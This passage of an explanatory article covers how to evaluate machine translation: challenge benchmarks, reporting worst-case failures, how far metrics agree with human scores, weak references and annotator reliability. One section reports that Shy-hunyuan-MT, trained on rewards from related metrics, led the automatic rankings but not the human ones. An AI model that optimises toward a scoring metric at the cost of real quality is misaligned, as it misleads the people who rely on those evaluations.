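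Contributors never saw the other 19 of the 29 systems tested, so nobody selected examples against them. These systems still passed only 7% of the examples on average, and the best, GPT-5.6 Luna, passed 21%. Contributors had evidently found problems that many systems share. But most of the 19 are older, smaller or specialised models, and Luna belongs to the same family as GPT-5.6 Sol, so these results don't show how a stronger model from another developer would do.

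The human score is high because each contributor's translation had to pass the contributor's own rules. When the verifier is Gemini 3.1 Pro, as it was during collection, 99.9% of the human translations pass, but only 90.0% pass with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. A perfect translator might therefore score well below 100% with some verifiers.

The annotators' scores are better evidence that the human translations are superior, but the size of the lead depends on the rules. The human translations scored 4.4 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's without the rules and 22.7 points higher with them. The rules may have helped the annotators notice mistakes they had missed, or led them to penalise mistakes they would otherwise have considered minor. In the second case, Gemini's pass rate of 43.8% makes its translations of these texts look worse than most readers would find them.

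Results for later models are scarce. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, gives pass rates of 1.32% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.66% for the 70-billion-parameter model. The report describes the smaller model as the better candidate for translation and notes that it outperformed Google Translate. But the benchmark is too hard to separate weak systems. The two rates correspond to 12 and 6 passes on 911 examples, which is a weak basis for a ranking.

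High scores on ordinary test sets don't show how well the newest models would do on difficult examples. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent, gives GPT-6.1 Sol 89.5, Claude Opus 5.5 89.2 and Gemini 4 Argon 87.1 on WMT's 2026 texts, using LLM judges with a general list of error types. On the Last Translation Benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol got a similar score, 87.2, from a generic judge but failed almost two thirds of the examples.

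Scoring rules written for individual examples don't necessarily produce low scores. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) tests the translation of text in pictures using criteria written for each image, and GPT-6 Astra scores between 72 and 86, depending on the type of picture. The task and scoring differ from those of the Last Translation Benchmark, but the comparison suggests that the latter's low pass rates are due in large part to the choice of examples.

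Zouhar and colleagues plan to keep updating the systems that contributors see, so that new releases of the benchmark stay difficult. Average pass rates on new releases could then remain low even as translation improves. To measure progress, a developer should test old and new systems on the same release.

### People or language models as authors

Zouhar and colleagues argue that generated examples are often unnatural, don't reflect what people translate and reveal little about why authentic texts are hard. They also expect automatic methods to miss problems that people know from everyday life, such as the French slang *mon pain* (literally "my bread") for a crush. In their experience, reviewers typically rejected submissions written by language models for being too generic or missing the point.

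MT-breaker's developers reply that the unusual texts are intentional, because most natural texts are easy for current systems and the developers want to see how badly a system can fail. Kalikman and colleagues add that expert-written challenge sets are expensive. Computing for the Last Translation Benchmark cost only about $0.12 per accepted example, but this excludes the labour of 260 contributors.

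The researcher Vilém Zouhar co-wrote the papers on all three generators as well as the benchmark, so the dispute is not between rival groups. Texts written by people can also be unnatural. Contributors were playing against the systems, and one submitted an English sentence without vowels, to be translated into German without vowels. The sentence about the nurses is grammatical, but few people would need to translate it.

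MT-breaker finds failures by trial and error, so the objection that language models can't foresee their own mistakes applies less to it. But it still needs an automatic score to detect a failure, and on the Last Translation Benchmark, generic judges gave high scores to translations that broke the rules. A generator guided by such scores will probably miss the same kinds of mistakes. People are therefore more useful for finding mistakes that read well, while generators are better at producing many variations on a known weakness.

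Human writing and automatic generation can be combined. Zouhar and colleagues had a language model adapt 100 human-written examples to five other target languages, with new rules and reference translations. After automatic checks and human review, about 31% were usable for a given language. Examples based on a difficult idiom in the source text were usually usable, but many that depended on the target language were not, since a rule about grammatical gender, for example, is useless for Chinese or Persian.

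Developers who write their own challenge sets can avoid some of these problems by keeping at least one system out of the writing process and having a second translator confirm that a good translation exists. They should also write examples in pairs. A system that uses masculine words for nurses regardless of context would pass the Czech example but fail a matching sentence about two nurses who share the women's record.

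## Scoring and reporting results so that failures stay visible

A system that scores 90 on each of ten segments has the same average as one that scores 98 on nine segments and 18 on the tenth. On the ESA scale, the first system's translations need hardly any proofreading, while one of the second system's needs redoing from scratch. The average doesn't show this difference, which would matter a great deal to a clinic that translates discharge letters.

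A significance test can even favour the erratic system. WMT uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for its official rankings, as Kocmi and colleagues explain in the 2025 findings. The test ranks the differences between two systems' scores by size, then adds up the ranks separately for the segments that each system wins. A 72-point failure therefore counts for more than an 8-point one, but not nine times as much. With 20 segments in the same proportions, the erratic system wins 18 segments by 8 points and loses two by 72 points, which gives rank totals of 171 for its wins and 39 for its losses. It would be rated significantly better, although the two averages are equal.

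### What to report beside the average

Separate averages for each domain are the easiest addition, and a developer who sampled the domains separately already has them. They help locate low scores, but a domain average can hide a disastrously translated segment just as an overall average can.

Reporting the share of segments with at least one major error makes such failures visible. For its task on automatic error detection, WMT (2026) calculates scores by subtracting 10 points from 100 for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one. A segment with a wrong dosage would therefore score 90, the same as a segment with four clumsy phrases, but only the first would count towards the share with major errors. A developer can also report the share of segments without any errors, which a translation agency can use to estimate how much text it could leave unedited.

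The average of the lowest tenth of scores shows how bad the worst translations are. In a test set of 200 segments, it covers the 20 lowest scores. Some of these will be low only because the annotator was strict, so the figure tends to be too pessimistic. If two people have scored every segment, the developer can reduce this bias by using one person's scores to pick the lowest tenth and averaging the other person's scores for the same segments.

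Each of these figures needs a confidence interval, and segments from one document are not independent. The developer can allow for this by resampling whole documents:

1. Draw as many documents at random as the test set contains, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Recalculate the figure from the segments of the drawn documents.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

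The same procedure works for one system's lead over another, provided both are scored on the same drawn documents. It isn't reliable for a domain with only two documents.

### From segments to documents

Most readers need a whole document to be right. In Cohere's human evaluation on WMT's 2024 texts, 15.8% of one system's segments contained a major error. If such errors occur independently, about 82% of ten-segment documents would contain at least one (1 − 0.842¹⁰). The same calculation gives 55% for French, where 7.6% of segments had a major error, and 97% for Korean, where 29.9% did.

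Errors in the same document probably aren't independent, though. The share of affected documents depends heavily on how the errors are spread, even if the share of segments stays at 15.8%:

| Spread of the errors | Ten-segment documents with a major error |
|---|---|
| As evenly as possible | 100% |
| Independently | 82% |
| Error rate of 60% in a fifth of the documents, 4.75% in the others | 51% |
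| In every segment of some documents and nowhere else | 15.8% |

When errors cluster, more documents are error-free, but the others contain more errors each. An agency that can recognise the bad documents would prefer this, since it could have a person translate those and publish the rest.

The developer should therefore count the affected documents instead of calculating their number from the segments. This requires scoring every segment of a document. The developer should also state the typical document length with the result, since a report of 30 segments has more chances to go wrong than a letter of three.

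### A lead that people did not confirm

A carefully chosen test set can still produce a misleading result if the scorer favours some systems for the wrong reasons. In 2025, the translation model Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in WMT's automatic ranking for all but one of the language pairs that people later scored. Its places in the human ranking, which include the human translation where WMT had one, were much more varied:

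| Language pair | Place in human ranking | Human score | Best system's human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| English–Russian | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| English–Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| English–Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |

Kocmi and colleagues suspect that the training caused the discrepancy. Shy-hunyuan-MT had learned from rewards based on a large version of the trained metric xCOMET and on an LLM judge with a GEMBA prompt. The automatic ranking used a smaller version of xCOMET and two other LLM judges with a GEMBA prompt. Training on one metric had apparently led the model to produce translations that score well on related metrics. It was still a good system, and in ten language pairs it was the best of the small open models.

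Other systems use a metric after training, by producing many translations of a text and keeping the one with the highest score. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that the automatic results might be biased in favour of such systems.

Many systems failed in a different way on Egyptian Arabic by writing Modern Standard Arabic instead, which probably explains Shy-hunyuan-MT's score of 3.2. Metrics such as CometKiwi don't take the target language or dialect as input, so they can give a high score to fluent text in the wrong one. The automatic ranking also determined which systems people scored, so it may have excluded some that wrote good Egyptian Arabic. For 2026, WMT planned to have people score nearly all systems and to publish no preliminary automatic ranking.

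### How well metrics agree with people

Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, compared automatic scores with WMT's human scores in two ways. The first column of figures below measures, roughly, how often a scorer and the annotators reach the same conclusion about which of two systems is better. The second measures how often they agree on which of two translations of the same text is better, or that the two are equally good. The figures are averages over 14 language pairs:

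| Scorer | Comparing systems | Comparing translations of one text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 as judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET (2022) | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| CometKiwi (2022) | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Sentinel-src-25 | 0.509 | 0.193 |

Sentinel-src-25 does not take the translations as input, so it can do no better than chance at identifying the better system. CometKiwi did barely better than chance, and even BLEU beat both trained metrics.

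Systems tuned on metrics explain part of this. When Lavie and colleagues left out systems probably tuned this way, COMET rose to 0.770 and CometKiwi to 0.551, while chrF and GPT-4.1 changed by less than 0.01. They also point to the difficult texts, longer segments and wider range of languages. They add that trained metrics do worse in domains they were not trained on and tend to give low scores to languages that had low scores in their training data. This is plausible, but they do not break down the results by domain, so the size of the effect is unknown.

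In their report on Cohere's translation model, Kocmi and colleagues compared metrics with human scores of 24,000 translated segments in ten languages. An LLM judge agreed with people 50.6% of the time, xCOMET 44.9% and a variant of BLEU 43.7%. The report presents this as confirmation of Lavie and colleagues' results, but it matches only their results for comparing systems. When they compared translations of the same text, as Cohere did, the BLEU variant scored higher than GPT-4.1, by 0.551 to 0.489. Cohere's newer judge, GPT-5.4, or its different texts could explain the reversal. Developers can't tell from either result which metric to trust in a new domain. It is safer to have people score a hundred or so segments from that domain and compare the metrics with their scores.

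The problem is worse with strong systems, because when two systems make hardly any errors, most of the remaining difference in a metric's scores comes from choices between correct wordings. Kocmi and colleagues say this happens with xCOMET on WMT's 2024 texts. On WMT24++, xCOMET scored Cohere's general-purpose model slightly higher than its translation model (81.0 to 80.6), whereas an LLM judge scored the general-purpose model 7 points below the translation model on the 2026 texts.

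The second result has its own weakness, because Cohere used LLM judges to filter its training data and to reward the model. Lavie and colleagues advise against evaluating a system with any metric used in its training. The judge in Cohere's comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol, may not have been used in training, but the case of Shy-hunyuan-MT suggests that even a related judge can cause bias.

Metrics tested on strong systems may also fail on weak ones. Lo, Larkin and Knowles (2023), in *Metric Score Landscape Challenge (MSLC23)*, scored partly trained systems that ranged from useless to mediocre. GEMBA-MQM, an LLM judge, gave nearly all segments from these systems the lowest possible score, so it could not distinguish between the systems. MaTESe, a trained metric, ranked some of them in reverse order. A developer working on a language with little training data could therefore improve a system considerably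 without seeing any change in its score.

Some organisations cannot send their texts to an outside company for scoring. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues found in *CompactQE* that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters matched human rankings of systems more closely than traditional neural metrics did. A hospital could run such a model on its own computers.

### Significant for the metric, invisible to people

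A lead can be statistically significant on a metric without being large enough for people to notice. Lavie and colleagues estimated the size of lead needed for an 80% chance of significance, first on the metric itself and then in human scores:

| Metric | Significant on the metric | Significant in human scores |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.87 | 3.0 |
| chrF | 0.66 | 2.8 |
| COMET (2022) | 0.0041 | 0.017 |
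| CometKiwi (2022) | 0.0046 | 0.048 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 1.5 | 6.1 |

The second lead is about four times as large as the first for most of these metrics, and ten times as large for CometKiwi. A significance test on metric scores only shows that the metric would probably score the same system higher on similar texts.

Metrics also miss many of the worst translations. Lavie and colleagues tested whether a low automatic score identifies translations to which an annotator had given less than 10 out of 100. Their measure, F1, combines the share of these translations that a scorer finds with the share of its alarms that are correct:

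| Scorer | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian | Icelandic | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second annotator | 98% | 78% | 86% | 46% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 84% | 39% | 74% | 54% | 15% |
| CometKiwi (2022) | 84% | 58% | 55% | 41% | 13% |
| chrF | 80% | 36% | 17% | 41% | 9% |
| Sentinel-src-25 | 76% | 18% | 8% | 26% | 13% |

The 84% for Egyptian Arabic is less impressive than it looks, because Sentinel-src-25 reaches 76% without using the translations. So many of the translations were disastrous that flagging every one would score well. In Bhojpuri and Serbian, where systems also used the wrong language or script, a second annotator found the failures much more reliably than any of these metrics. In Russian, neither the metrics nor the second annotator did well, so many of the lowest scores there may reflect one person's judgement. All these figures are also biased upward, because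 the researchers used the human scores to choose the threshold at which each scorer flags a failure.

### When the reference is worse than the systems

On difficult texts, the human reference translation may not be the best one. At WMT in 2025, for example, ten English–Chinese systems scored above it. Once systems translate better than the reference, further improvements can make their output less similar to it and lower their scores on overlap metrics such as BLEU. If the translator misread "a draw at home" as a tied match, a system that translates the phrase correctly loses points.

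Lavie and colleagues compared five language pairs in which the human translation ranked first with three in which it ranked low. Agreement with human rankings of the systems was about 0.15 lower in the second group for BLEU and chrF, and 0.04 lower for COMET. For several LLM judges that use no reference, it was up to 0.20 higher. Bad references are probably not the only reason, because the first group includes Egyptian Arabic, where a reference in the right dialect helps a metric penalise Modern Standard Arabic.

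References made by correcting machine output, as WMT encouraged for 2026, keep much of the original system's wording, so overlap metrics will favour that system. A developer should state how the references were made. If annotators also score the human translation, without being told which one it is, the developer can tell whether a low score comes from a poor system or from a text that is hard for anyone.

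### How far human scores can be trusted

In 2025, WMT had every annotator in a language pair score the same set of control translations. The correlation between annotators ranged from 0.17 for English–Maasai to 0.96 for English–Egyptian Arabic, with English–Chinese at 0.23. A high correlation doesn't necessarily mean the annotators were careful. In Egyptian Arabic, many translations were in the wrong dialect and scored close to zero, so it was easy to agree on which were bad. In Chinese, most translations were good, so annotators had to agree on much smaller differences. Correlation also doesn't measure differences in strictness, since two annotators' scores correlate perfectly even if one always gives 20 points less than the other.

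The average difference in points is easier to interpret. In their English–Japanese experiment with contrastive ESA, Zouhar and colleagues found that two annotators differed by 20 points on average when they saw one translation at a time, and by 17 when they saw three side by side. Time per segment fell from 78 to 54 seconds. However, when annotators scored the same translation twice, they were no more consistent with three on the screen (10.5 points apart) than with one (9.7).

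When annotators' scores differ by 20 points, one score is an unreliable measure of a segment's quality. An average over many segments is much more reliable. If the annotators' deviations are independent and normally distributed, they add only about 1.3 points to the standard error of an average over 200 segments.

But deviations do not cancel out if one strict annotator scores a whole domain. WMT gave annotators tasks of about an hour, each with texts from one domain translated by several systems. This protects comparisons between systems, but with only two annotators, as in English–Ukrainian, a domain's low score could be partly due to one annotator's strictness. A developer can prevent this by giving every annotator texts from every domain.

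Annotators also need rules for problems that affect whole translations. WMT had asked for Serbian translations in Cyrillic, but Serbian is also written in Latin letters. Some annotators marked every word of a Latin-script translation as wrong, and their scores for such translations ranged from 10 to 90 points.

WMT scores only the half of the texts with the most varied translations, which also affects what the average means. If a system averages 80 on that half and would average 94 on the other, the published score is 80, although the average for the whole test set would be 87. Leaving out the other half can also hide mistakes that every system makes in nearly the same words. Scoring a random sample of about 40 segments from that half would reveal such mistakes, and weighting each half's average by 0.5 would restore the average for the whole set.

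### An example of a complete report

This imagined report is for a city council that has its texts translated from English into Polish:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target population | Texts the council had translated from January to June 2026. By number of words, 60% were letters, 30% web pages and 10% social media posts |
| Test set | 240 segments from 160 whole documents, drawn at random within each kind of text |
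| Scoring | Two professional translators scored every segment with ESA, without knowing which translation was human. Their scores differed by 14 points on average |
| Major errors | Counted only if both translators marked one |
| References | An agency translated the texts from scratch |
| Worst failure | A letter gave a tenant until 30 May to appeal, and the translation said 3 May |
| Not covered | Contracts, and documents of more than two segments |

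| | Letters | Web pages | Posts | Weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score (95% interval) | 91 (88–94) | 88 (84–92) | 74 (68–80) | 88.4 (86–91) |
| Average score of human translation | 94 | 93 | 88 | 93.1 |
| Average of lowest tenth | 52 | 47 | 21 | – |
| Segments with a major error | 10% | 15% | 30% | 13.5% |
| Documents with a major error | 7 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 24 of 80 | – |

The other figures are a reason to have people translate the posts and check every letter, even though the average of 88.4 suggests that the translations are almost ready to publish. With seven faulty letters out of 40, the true share of faulty letters is probably between about 9% and 32%.

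### Questions to ask about a published average

- Which texts is the score supposed to describe, and do the weights match their mix?
- Did the developer choose the texts at random, for their difficulty or because the systems' translations differed?
- Who or what gave the scores, and did any of the systems use a similar metric in training or to choose between translations?
- How did the human translation score, and did its translator start from machine output?
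- How many segments and how many documents contain a major error?
- How many documents does each domain have, and is the lead larger than an interval based on documents would allow?
- How far apart were two annotators on the same translation, and did the same people score every system and every domain?
- What was the worst translation?
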